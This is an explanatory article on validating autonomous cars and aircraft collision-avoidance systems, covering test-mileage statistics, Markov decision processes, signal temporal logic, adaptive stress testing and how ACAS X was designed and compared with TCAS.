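# Validating autonomous aircraft and cars with simulation, decision theory, control theory and reinforcement learning

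## What validation must show, and why road and flight tests alone cannot show it

Safety validation means finding out how an autonomous vehicle can fail, and how often it will, before it operates around people. The vehicle may be a driverless car, a drone, or an airliner whose collision-avoidance computer tells the pilots to climb or descend. Software in such a vehicle reads its sensors and chooses an action many times a second, and a bad choice can kill people. Engineers still test vehicles by running them, but a system good enough to release fails so rarely that nobody can drive or fly it long enough to measure the failure rate. Validation therefore relies on simulation, along with tools from control theory, decision theory and reinforcement learning.

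Much of the work began with aircraft collision avoidance. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer, modelled air traffic at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and his early work there led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots, according to *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), an interview with him from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He now directs a Stanford laboratory that has worked on validation with NASA's Ames Research Center. As of early October 2026, the group's textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), was due out about 10 November. Kochenderfer and his co-authors Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss have put a preview online, alongside earlier volumes in a series that began with Kochenderfer and Wheeler's *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019). According to Penguin Random House's description, the book starts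 with sampling methods, which look for failures and estimate their probability, then covers formal methods, which prove limits on what a system can do, and monitoring in operation.

### A car that must stop in time

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Once its sensors detect the obstacle, the software takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s². During the delay the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), which here is 400/14 ≈ 28.6 metres. The car therefore needs 38.6 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle if it detects it any closer than that.

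Detection distance varies with the light, the rain and the look of the obstacle. Suppose it is normally distributed with a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. Then 38.6 metres is 4.29 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a shorter detection distance is about 9 in a million, so the car fails roughly once in 110,000 approaches.

The car with its software is the *system under test*. The *environment* is everything the system interacts with: the obstacle, the road, the weather, other people and even the errors of the car's own sensors. A *disturbance* is anything random in the environment that a tester can vary in simulation, and a *disturbance model* specifies how likely each disturbance is. In this example, the only disturbance is the detection distance, and its disturbance model is the normal distribution.

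Real encounters need a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each moment. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write x for that sequence, p(x) for its likelihood, and f for the simulation that turns it into a history of states, f(x). They hold the system and the rules of the environment fixed, so two runs can differ only in their disturbances. The failure probability is then the share of p that falls on the failing runs:

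P(fail) = E[ 1{f(x) breaks the safety property} ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not, and E is the average over runs drawn from p. For the braking car this average is the 9 in a million. For a car in traffic nobody can write it down. If another driver has ten options each second, a thirty-second encounter already has 10³⁰ possible sequences.

Such encounters run in a *closed loop*, meaning the system's actions change the environment, which changes what the system observes next. Recorded drives therefore make poor tests of a new driving program. If the new program brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind would react differently, but the recording doesn't contain that reaction or anything that follows from it. The tester needs a simulation in which other road users respond to the program's actions.

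Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Corso and colleagues define verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose where it will operate. Suppose the braking car's specification requires it to decelerate at 7 m/s² within 0.5 seconds of detecting an obstacle. The car can meet this requirement every time, and a track test will confirm it, but the car still hits 9 obstacles in a million because the specification sets no requirement for how far the sensors see. A verified system can therefore be unsafe if a requirement is wrong or missing.

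### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure probability per trial is p, a record this clean had a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the probability of failure per trial were higher than 3 in 1,000, a thousand trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. Such a record therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the probability is under 3 in 1,000, however well the system behaved in the trials.

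To show that the braking car fails less than once in 100,000 approaches, a tester needs about 300,000 real approaches without a collision. At five minutes each, these would take one car nearly three years of driving day and night. The car would probably fail this test even though its true failure probability, 9 in a million, meets the target. It would have 2.7 collisions on average in 300,000 approaches, and the chance of having none is under 7%. After a collision the tester must run more approaches, because one failure raises the 3 in the bound to 4.7 and two raise it to 6.3. The car is only about 9% better than the target, and the tester would need roughly 70 million approaches for an 80% chance of proving that it meets the target. Much of the testing is needed because this margin is so small. Even a very safe system needs a lot of testing to show that it is safe enough, but the amount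 needed for a system that only just qualifies is impractical.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which had 55 cars at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

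The 275 million is a floor, because it assumes a car that kills nobody during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles for cars that do have failures, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failure in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
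| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would need about five centuries to drive the 11 billion miles. If the improvement over human drivers is 5% rather than 20%, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles. The requirements in the right-hand columns are much lower, and a developer with a large fleet can draw some conclusions about crashes within a few years. Mileage does not show how far a low crash rate implies a low death rate.

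Some of these numbers have drawn fair criticism. The blog Driverless Future pointed out in 2016 that RAND should have divided fatal crashes, not deaths, by miles, because two people who die in the same car are not two independent failures. The blog counted 32,166 fatal crashes against 35,091 deaths, so the correction lowers the human failure rate by about 8% and slightly increases the test miles needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rest on the Gaussian (normal) distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little for RAND's best-known figures. The 275 million miles comes from an exact formula, and over 11 billion miles the cars in the example would cause about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to be accurate. It matters a lot for very safe cars. For a car 90% safer than human drivers, RAND's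 formula for the bottom row of the table gives about 70 million miles. That can't be right, since even a flawless car needs 275 million, so the exact bound is the better one to use for such cars.

The human benchmark has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. By the 3/n bound, showing a rate no higher than 2025's would take 272 million miles without a death. If the blog's ratio of deaths to fatal crashes still holds, the 2025 rate is equivalent to 1.01 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the requirement is just under 300 million miles without a fatal crash. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02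 deaths per 100 million miles, though the first-half rate tends to be lower than the full-year rate.

A national average is also a rough standard for a car that drives in one city. NHTSA estimates that 2025 rates range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. By the same arithmetic, a car would have to cover about 640 million miles without a death to show that it matches drivers in Rhode Island, and about 190 million to show the same in New Mexico. The number of test miles needed therefore depends on the *operational design domain*, which is the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

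All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the driving to come. Ten million miles on dry motorways are weak evidence about a school street in snow. After a software update, miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if someone can argue that the change did not make the car less safe. Deployed fleets such as Waymo's robotaxis do drive enough miles for the statistics, but by then the public is already in and around the cars.

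### Aircraft software, and the shortcuts that do not work

Aviation faced the same problem earlier and in a more severe form. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA Langley paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, starts from a customary requirement for flight-critical systems, a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement averages about 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years. With ten copies it is 114,155 years, and with ten thousand it is 114. Butler and Finelli judged that such equipment was usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

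Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and is either right or wrong on a given input. Inputs arrive at random, so a program with a hidden fault also fails at random, when an input exposes the fault. If each input has probability p of doing so and the program handles K inputs per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). Flight control software takes about ten inputs a second, so p must stay below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the requirement.

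Testing a program and fixing each bug as it appears would take too long to reach the required failure rate. Butler and Finelli estimated how long by extrapolating the improvement in six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of its failure rates predicts that it will reach the required level once programmers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so a tester running ten inputs a second would wait 340,000 years to see it. The waits for the other five programs were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extrapolating from six points across eleven orders of magnitude is unreliable for any real program, but the conclusion does not depend on the fitted line, because a tester who relies on chance needs about N inputs to find a fault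 that appears once in N inputs.

Redundancy helps less when the redundant programs fail on the same inputs. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue that this independence is doubtful because different programmers can make mistakes on the same hard case. An experiment to rule this out at such low failure rates would take as long as the test it was meant to replace.

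The remaining option is to run the tests faster than real time. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, running tests a thousand times faster than operation shortens the wait for the last bug in the six programs to between 19 and 66 years. Butler and Finelli did not think this would work for flight control, where inputs come too quickly and checking each answer often takes longer than computing it. Cheap computing has weakened this part of their case. A thousand processors, each simulating flight ten thousand times faster than real time, would get through 10 billion hours in about six weeks. Detailed simulations run far slower than that, and Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that developers often run huge numbers of them, at great expense, before they find a single failure. Better algorithms can at least reduce that expense. The harder problem is that every simulated hour depends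 on a model. Three hundred thousand simulated approaches of the braking car take a moment on a laptop, but the results assume that detection distance follows a normal distribution exactly, even more than four standard deviations from the mean, where hardly anyone has measurements.

### One formalism for the designer, the tester and the approver

What makes a systematic search of such a model possible is a common mathematical form for step-by-step choice, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each step. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action only, and not on how the process got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state or, where the system has only noisy measurements to go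 on, for each history of observations. If V(s) is the largest total reward that any policy can expect from state s onwards, then

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best action weighs the immediate reward against the value of wherever it is likely to lead.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, supplies the equations in T for how a car or an aircraft responds to a command. It can also give guarantees that involve no probabilities. If the sensors always detect an obstacle from at least 45 metres away and the brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s², the car needs at most 43.3 metres to brake and always stops in time. This guarantee depends on both bounds being true, and the first is false if the detection distance is normally distributed.

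When failure remains possible, someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Decision theory provides a way to do this by combining the probability of each outcome with how bad it would be. If the car brakes from 18 m/s instead of 20, it needs only 32.1 metres to stop, and its failure probability drops from 9 in a million to about 1 in 80 million. The normal distribution is unreliable that far into its tail, but it is reasonable to conclude that slowing down reduces the risk. Whether that reduction justifies a slower journey depends on how bad a collision would be and how often the car meets an obstacle.

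The braking car problem involves so few choices that it can be solved by hand, but larger problems quickly become too big to solve exactly. If seven numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft and each can take 20 values, a table of V has 1.28 billion entries, and every further aircraft multiplies that number. Reinforcement learning replaces the exact table with an approximate policy, which the algorithm improves by playing through many simulated runs and tracking which actions led to high reward. It can handle problems too large for any other method, but usually without any guarantee of how close the result is to the best.

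The car's designer uses the MDP in the standard way, to find a driving policy. The actions are the car's, the disturbances are drawn at random from the disturbance model, and the reward includes a large penalty for a collision and a small one for needless braking.

The tester holds that policy fixed, treats the car as part of the environment, and chooses the disturbances. Runs that end in failure receive a reward, which is larger when their disturbances are more likely. Corso and colleagues describe this use of reinforcement learning as a search for a policy that maps states of the environment to disturbances that make the system fail. Adaptive stress testing is the best-known method of this kind. For the braking car, the most likely failure is a detection at just under 38.6 metres, because the normal curve is higher there than at any shorter distance.

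An approver, such as a regulator or a company's safety board, has far fewer actions to choose from: release the system, refuse it, or ask for more tests. The unknown state is the true failure rate, which the approver knows only through the tester's estimate. The reward depends on how many crashes the system would cause and how many it would prevent. More testing costs money and delays the decision, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change that decision.

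The shared form lets the approver use the tester's failure probability directly in the decision, and lets the designer train against the failures the tester found. But it also spreads mistakes. If the disturbance model understates some disturbances, a policy optimised against it will appear to handle them well, and a tester who uses the same model will confirm that result. Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI in an interview that simulation can only help build a safety case, because one could always run more simulations and there is no hard guarantee that the model missed nothing. He recommends following the simulation studies with a limited deployment, as Waymo did in San Francisco, and using the experience from the road to update the models before the service expands.

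## Define failure and weigh its cost against other costs

Designers and testers both need a definition of failure that a program can apply to any simulated run. A simulator outputs a list of positions and speeds at successive moments, so a rule like "do not hit anything" has to be written as a calculation on that list. Engineers often write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, a notation whose formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold and specify when the comparison must hold.

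For the braking car, let d be the gap to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second, with time running from the moment of detection. Three possible requirements are:

□[0,6] (d > 0)

◇[0,4] (v < 1)

□[0,6] (obstacle detected → ◇[0,0.5] brakes on)

The square means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and the brackets give the time window in seconds. The first formula requires the gap to stay above zero for six seconds. The second requires the speed to drop below 1 m/s at some moment in the first four seconds. The third puts one operator inside another to require that whenever the car detects the obstacle, its brakes come on within half a second.

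A plain true or false gives a search program little to work with, because a run that almost failed looks the same as one that was never in danger. *Robustness* replaces the verdict with a signed number. For a single comparison it is the margin, so d > 0 has robustness d, and v < 1 has robustness 1 − v. The two time operators then take the worst and the best moment in the window:

robustness of □[a,b] φ = minimum of φ's robustness between a and b

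robustness of ◇[a,b] φ = maximum of φ's robustness between a and b

"And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. A positive result means the run met the requirement, and a negative one means it failed.

In one run, the car detects the obstacle at 45 metres, and in another, at 35. In both, it travels 10 metres before it brakes and stops after 3.36 seconds.

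| Seconds after detection | Gap, detection at 45 m | Gap, detection at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 25.9 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| 3.36 (stopped) | 6.4 | −3.6 |

The first requirement has a robustness of 6.4 metres in the first run, which passes, and −3.6 metres in the second, which fails. A real car could not produce a negative gap, because it would hit the obstacle after about 2.3 seconds, at 7 m/s. The simulation continues past contact because otherwise every crash would score zero, and a search could not distinguish a slight touch from a crash at full speed.

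The second requirement has robustness 1 − 0 = 1 m/s in both runs because the braking is identical (the simulation lets the second car pass through the obstacle). On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it is still moving at 6 m/s after four seconds, and the robustness is −5 m/s. This car needs 60 metres to stop, so if it detects the obstacle at 65 metres, it stops 5 metres short, meeting the first requirement but failing the second.

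One weakness of joining the two requirements with "and" is that the score depends on the units. The first run scores the smaller of 6.4 metres and 1 metre per second, which is 1. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same run scores 3.6. The tester has to divide each margin by some scale to make them comparable. The choice of scales determines which requirement a search will concentrate on, so even a pass-or-fail specification can involve a judgement about which requirement matters more.

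Robustness also does not measure how likely a run is. The braking car's lowest possible robustness is −38.6 metres, when it detects the obstacle only on contact, but under the disturbance model that is twelve standard deviations from the mean. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) write in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that earlier falsification programs look for the run with the lowest robustness, while their method looks for the most likely failure.

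### What a yes-or-no failure leaves out

A car that detects the obstacle at 38 metres hits it at 2.8 m/s, about jogging speed. A car that detects it at 20 metres hits it at 16 m/s, with more than thirty times the energy. Each collision counts as one failure, while a run in which the car detects the obstacle at 39 metres and stops 40 centimetres short counts as a success.

Aviation handles near misses by counting them as failures. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In the notation above, a safe encounter satisfies

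□ (horizontal distance ≥ 500 or vertical distance ≥ 100)

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the probability that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is an actual collision below 0.1. Counting every NMAC as a failure therefore gives testers more than ten times as many events as counting only collisions, and it lets them treat each aircraft as a point without modelling its shape. However, most of the failures counted this way are not collisions.

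Blame is harder to express in a formula. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a crash that the system under test could not have avoided. A designer learns little from such a run. Aircraft engineers similarly distinguish *unresolved* NMACs, which happen with or without the avoidance system, from *induced* ones, which happen only because the system intervened. Induced NMACs typically get more attention, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*.

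The most serious omission is the cost of avoiding failure. A car kept in a garage satisfies □ (d > 0). Braking hard at every shadow nearly satisfies it too, but passengers will stop using a car that does this, and the drivers behind may run into it.

A *cost function* puts all this on one scale by giving each kind of outcome a weight and adding them up. Slowing the braking car to 18 m/s prevents nearly all of its 9 collisions per million obstacles. If the car meets an obstacle every 10 kilometres, the lower speed adds 56 seconds of travel per obstacle. Preventing one collision then adds about 6 million seconds, or ten weeks, of travelling time, spread over more than a hundred thousand obstacles. The slower speed is worthwhile if a collision is worse than that total delay.

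Many people will object to this calculation, especially if the collision kills someone. Any weight given to a death is open to dispute, because nobody can derive the right weight from engineering and the people who gain from a faster journey may not be the people at risk.

The usual reply is that the system has a weight already. Suppose the car's software estimates a probability q that a blurred shape ahead is a real obstacle. Braking costs c either way, and driving on costs C if the obstacle is real, so braking is the cheaper choice when

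q > c / C

A developer who sets the software to brake at q = 1% is implicitly treating a collision as 100 times as bad as a hard braking. Setting another part of the same software to brake at 5% implies that the same collision is only 20 times as bad. This inconsistency is probably unintended, and a single threshold between the two could prevent more collisions with the same amount of braking.

The reply is right that the number is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Making the weight infinite would not work, because every available action carries some chance of a collision. Every action would then have an infinite expected penalty, and the program could not rank braking above accelerating.

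A more modest approach is to choose the outcomes first and adjust the weights until the system achieves them. People can then debate collision rates and alert rates, which they understand better than weights. This still involves a trade-off between the two rates, but it comes from a choice between visible results. The developers of ACAS X largely worked this way. Holland and colleagues report that the system had to do at least as well as its predecessor on every measure. Katz and colleagues also describe *preference elicitation*, in which analysts infer, without asking anyone to name a weight, how regulators, manufacturers and pilots want to balance safety against disruption.

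### From rules to a table

ACAS X is the clearest example of a safety system that engineers designed from an explicit cost function. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), has been widely used since the mid-1990s and is based on rules. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

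The collision avoidance system TCAS works well when pilots behave as its rules assume. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told the crew of one aircraft to climb and the crew of the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that reversing the advisory to the other crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. Such changes are slow because each rule interacts with many others. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

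The designers of ACAS X formulated a Markov decision process and used a computer to derive the logic from it. In the version that gives vertical advisories, the state has five parts: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. This time replaces a full description of the horizontal geometry, which vertical advisories cannot change, and keeps the problem small enough to solve.

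The actions are the advisories. The system can stay silent, tell the pilots not to climb or not to descend, limit their vertical speed, or tell them to level off or to maintain their present rate. It can also order a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and strengthen that to 2,500. Transitions between states are random. The other aircraft accelerates up or down according to a normal distribution, and a pilot who has not yet responded has a fixed probability of doing so each second. Modelling the pilot's response as random matters because logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when they don't, as Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*.

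Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the costs in words: large for an NMAC, small for an advisory, with further costs for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper rate. The logic minimises the sum

c₁ × P(NMAC) + c₂ × E[advisories] + c₃ × E[reversals] + c₄ × E[strengthenings]

where E is the average number per encounter.

### Working backwards from the collision

The computer finds the minimum by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works back one step at a time. In a toy example with invented numbers, we divide the altitude difference into bands and count an NMAC if both aircraft are in the same band when they meet. In a second without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its band with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one band with probability 0.2 each. In a second with a climb advisory, it rises one band with probability 0.8, rises two with probability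 0.1 and stays in its band with probability 0.1. A descend advisory has the same probabilities, but for downward movement. We assign a cost of 1,000 to an NMAC and 1 to each second of advisory.

One second before they meet, with both aircraft in the same band, silence costs 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 on average, and a climb advisory costs 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. The computer stores 101 as the cost of that state. If the aircraft is one band above the other, a climb advisory makes it safe for a cost of 1, and two bands away it is safe with no advisory at all. These stored values are enough to work out the column before. Two seconds out and in the same band, a climb advisory costs 1 + 0.1 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 11.9. Continuing in this way gives, for aircraft in the same band:

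| Seconds before they meet | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of a climb advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 101 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 7.58 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2.362 | 2.359 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.40 |

Five seconds out, waiting is better, because the aircraft may drift apart and there is still time to climb if they don't. At four seconds, waiting and climbing are almost equally good.

Doubling the cost of an advisory to 2 delays the first advisory from four seconds out to three. For aircraft that start in the same band five seconds out, the average time under an advisory falls from 1.92 to 1.56 seconds, and the chance of an NMAC rises from 6 to 44 in 100,000. Anyone who prefers the earlier alert therefore accepts an extra 0.36 seconds of advisory per encounter to prevent 38 NMACs in 100,000 encounters. That preference treats an NMAC as worse than about 950 seconds of advisories, whether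 it is expressed through costs or as a fixed rule to alert at four seconds.

The real problem needs as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues report solving it in about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table takes up about 300 megabytes before compression. The model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the backward calculation accounts for all of them without listing any.

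Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the best policy is to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which one will end up higher, because an early advisory might be unnecessary, or might be in the wrong direction and need reversing. TCAS does not delay alerts this way. In a simplified model where pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the optimal logic also issues no alert in the last five seconds, since the model penalizes advisories and one given that late can no longer help. This is an artefact of the response model. If some pilots can respond at once, the optimal logic issues alerts closer to the collision.

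In flight, the system looks up the table once a second. Its sensors don't give the exact state, so it keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight, and averages the table's costs over them:

cost of advisory a = Σ (weight of state s) × (table cost of a in s)

It then chooses the advisory with the lowest average. The method is fast, but it evaluates each advisory as if all uncertainty about the state would vanish after the next step, so it is only approximately optimal. At this stage the system also adds costs that were not part of the optimisation, for instance to discourage descents near the ground and to rule out advisories that conflict with the other aircraft's. With several intruders nearby, the system scores each advisory by its worst result against any one of them. These additions are sensible, but with them the finished system is no longer the exact solution of the original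 problem, and only testing can show how well it performs.

### Retuning the costs

The first costs produced some bad behaviour. Holland and colleagues describe how the team went through nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. The team simulated each version on millions of artificial encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones in which TCAS had issued an alert, compared the results with those of TCAS, and changed the costs.

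The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. An infinite cost works here because the system can always avoid reversing twice, but it would not work for collisions, which the system can't always avoid. The last version reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

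The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones, which tell a crew to climb or descend when they had not planned to. The costs assigned to disruptive and mild advisories had been too similar. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a term that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Advisories to level off, which pilots often intended to do anyway, then replaced many of the climbs and descents. In the final version, disruptive alerts were 28% below the TCAS level. Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots dislike, went from 54% above the TCAS level to 53% below it.

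ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the gentlest advisory that should work and sometimes has to issue a stronger one.

An optimiser can only weigh costs in situations that its model includes. The 2012 logic issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, an increase of over a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to nobody having modelled those approaches explicitly. Raising the cost of an alert would have been a poor fix, because it would have applied everywhere, including where alerts are needed. The developers instead built a separate table for parallel approaches, which became a variant called ACAS Xo.

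### How much better than TCAS?

The standard measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Published comparisons with TCAS differ a good deal:

| Source | Reduction in NMAC risk relative to TCAS | Alerts relative to TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | 46% (risk ratio 0.0896 to 0.0480) | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | 59% (0.0360 to 0.0148) | 50% or 59% fewer |

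The 46% is calculated from the printed risk ratios. Kochenderfer and colleagues give both 47% and 54%, but the 54% looks like the share of the risk that remains. Holland and colleagues give a 59% reduction in alerts in their abstract and 50% in their results.

The risk ratio of TCAS itself falls from 0.0896 to 0.0360 between the two papers. Changes to ACAS X can't explain that, so the test conditions must have differed. Whether the other aircraft also carries the system matters a great deal. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. Percentages from different tests are therefore a poor guide to whether ACAS X was improving. They also apply only to the small share of NMACs that TCAS doesn't prevent. In the 2013 test, TCAS already prevented 96.4% of NMACs, and ACAS X raised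 that to 98.5%.

A later assessment found a smaller gain for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, estimates that ACAS Xa reduces the probability of an NMAC by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

The best short answer for the system that airlines can install is therefore about a fifth. The advantage should be larger when a pilot does not follow an advisory, as at Überlingen, because the logic treats pilot behaviour as uncertain. All these figures come from simulation and depend on the encounter models used. Europe has its own model, adapted from the American one. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used it to compare ACAS Xa, after a later change, with TCAS 7.1 on close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Averages can hide particular weaknesses,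 so Lee and colleagues searched prototypes of ACAS X for likely NMACs and reported their findings to the developers.

### The variants now

Adapting the system to a different aircraft means changing the advisories, the motion model and the costs, then solving the problem again. This has produced a family of systems at different stages.

ACAS Xa and Xo are the furthest along. RTCA, the American body that sets avionics standards, published the standards for them in 2018 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)*. ICAO has accepted them since November 2022 as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1, so airlines may install the new system but need not replace the old one. Both systems will be in use for a long time, and ACAS Xa uses the same messages as TCAS to make sure that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. According to EUROCONTROL's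 *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo are the only systems that satisfy the current European mandate.

ACAS Xu is for large unmanned aircraft, which often cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so it uses gentler vertical advisories and adds turn advisories. A second table covers the horizontal geometry. RTCA and its European counterpart considered its standard, DO-386, for approval at a joint meeting in September 2020 (RTCA, 2020). Another variant, ACAS sXu, is for small drones.

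ACAS Xr, for helicopters and planned electric air taxis, was still to come when Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025. They see a need for it in the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington, D.C., which happened even though TCAS performed as intended. NASA (2023) describes a version of Xr that suggests manoeuvres about 90 seconds before the closest approach and orders them at about 30. Light aircraft remain the largest gap in collision avoidance. American general aviation has about one mid-air collision in every 4 million flight hours, compared with one in 650 million for jet transports worldwide, and few of its aircraft have any collision avoidance system.

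The definition of failure could change for small drones. The 500-by-100-foot NMAC volume reflects the size of aircraft with people on board, and researchers have proposed smaller volumes for encounters between drones. A smaller volume would permit closer passes and fewer alerts. But the estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision applies to the larger volume and to aircraft with people on board, so researchers would have to recalculate it before using NMAC counts to estimate drone collisions.

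## Build the simulator and check it against the real world

The simulator for the braking car is tiny. It draws a detection distance from a normal distribution, calculates the car's stopping distance, and compares the two. The braking formula models the car's *dynamics*, meaning how the car moves in response to a command. The random detection distance models the sensors, and the speed of 20 m/s is the initial state. Most simulators also need a model of other drivers, pilots or pedestrians.

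Engineers usually take the dynamics from physics and measure a few constants, such as tyre grip. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulator at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that treats each aircraft as a point with limits on its acceleration. It has separate models for the sensors, the pilot's response to an advisory, delays in controlling an unmanned aircraft, and the chance that a pilot spots the other aircraft by eye.

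Sensor models differ in how much of the system they test. Some give the driving software a list of nearby objects and their positions, with errors added. This is fast, but it can produce only the perception errors programmed into it. Others generate camera images and lidar returns (lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance), so the perception software runs too. These need far more computing, and the images must be good enough for the software to react as it would to real ones.

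Traffic and initial states come from four kinds of source:

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write them | Works where nobody has data | The probabilities are guesses |
| A statistical model fitted to data | Gives each situation a probability | Leaves out whatever the data left out |
| Replay of recorded drives or flights | The situations really happened | Recorded people do not react |
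| A learned world model generates them | Can show scenes nobody recorded | Gives no probabilities and is hard to check |

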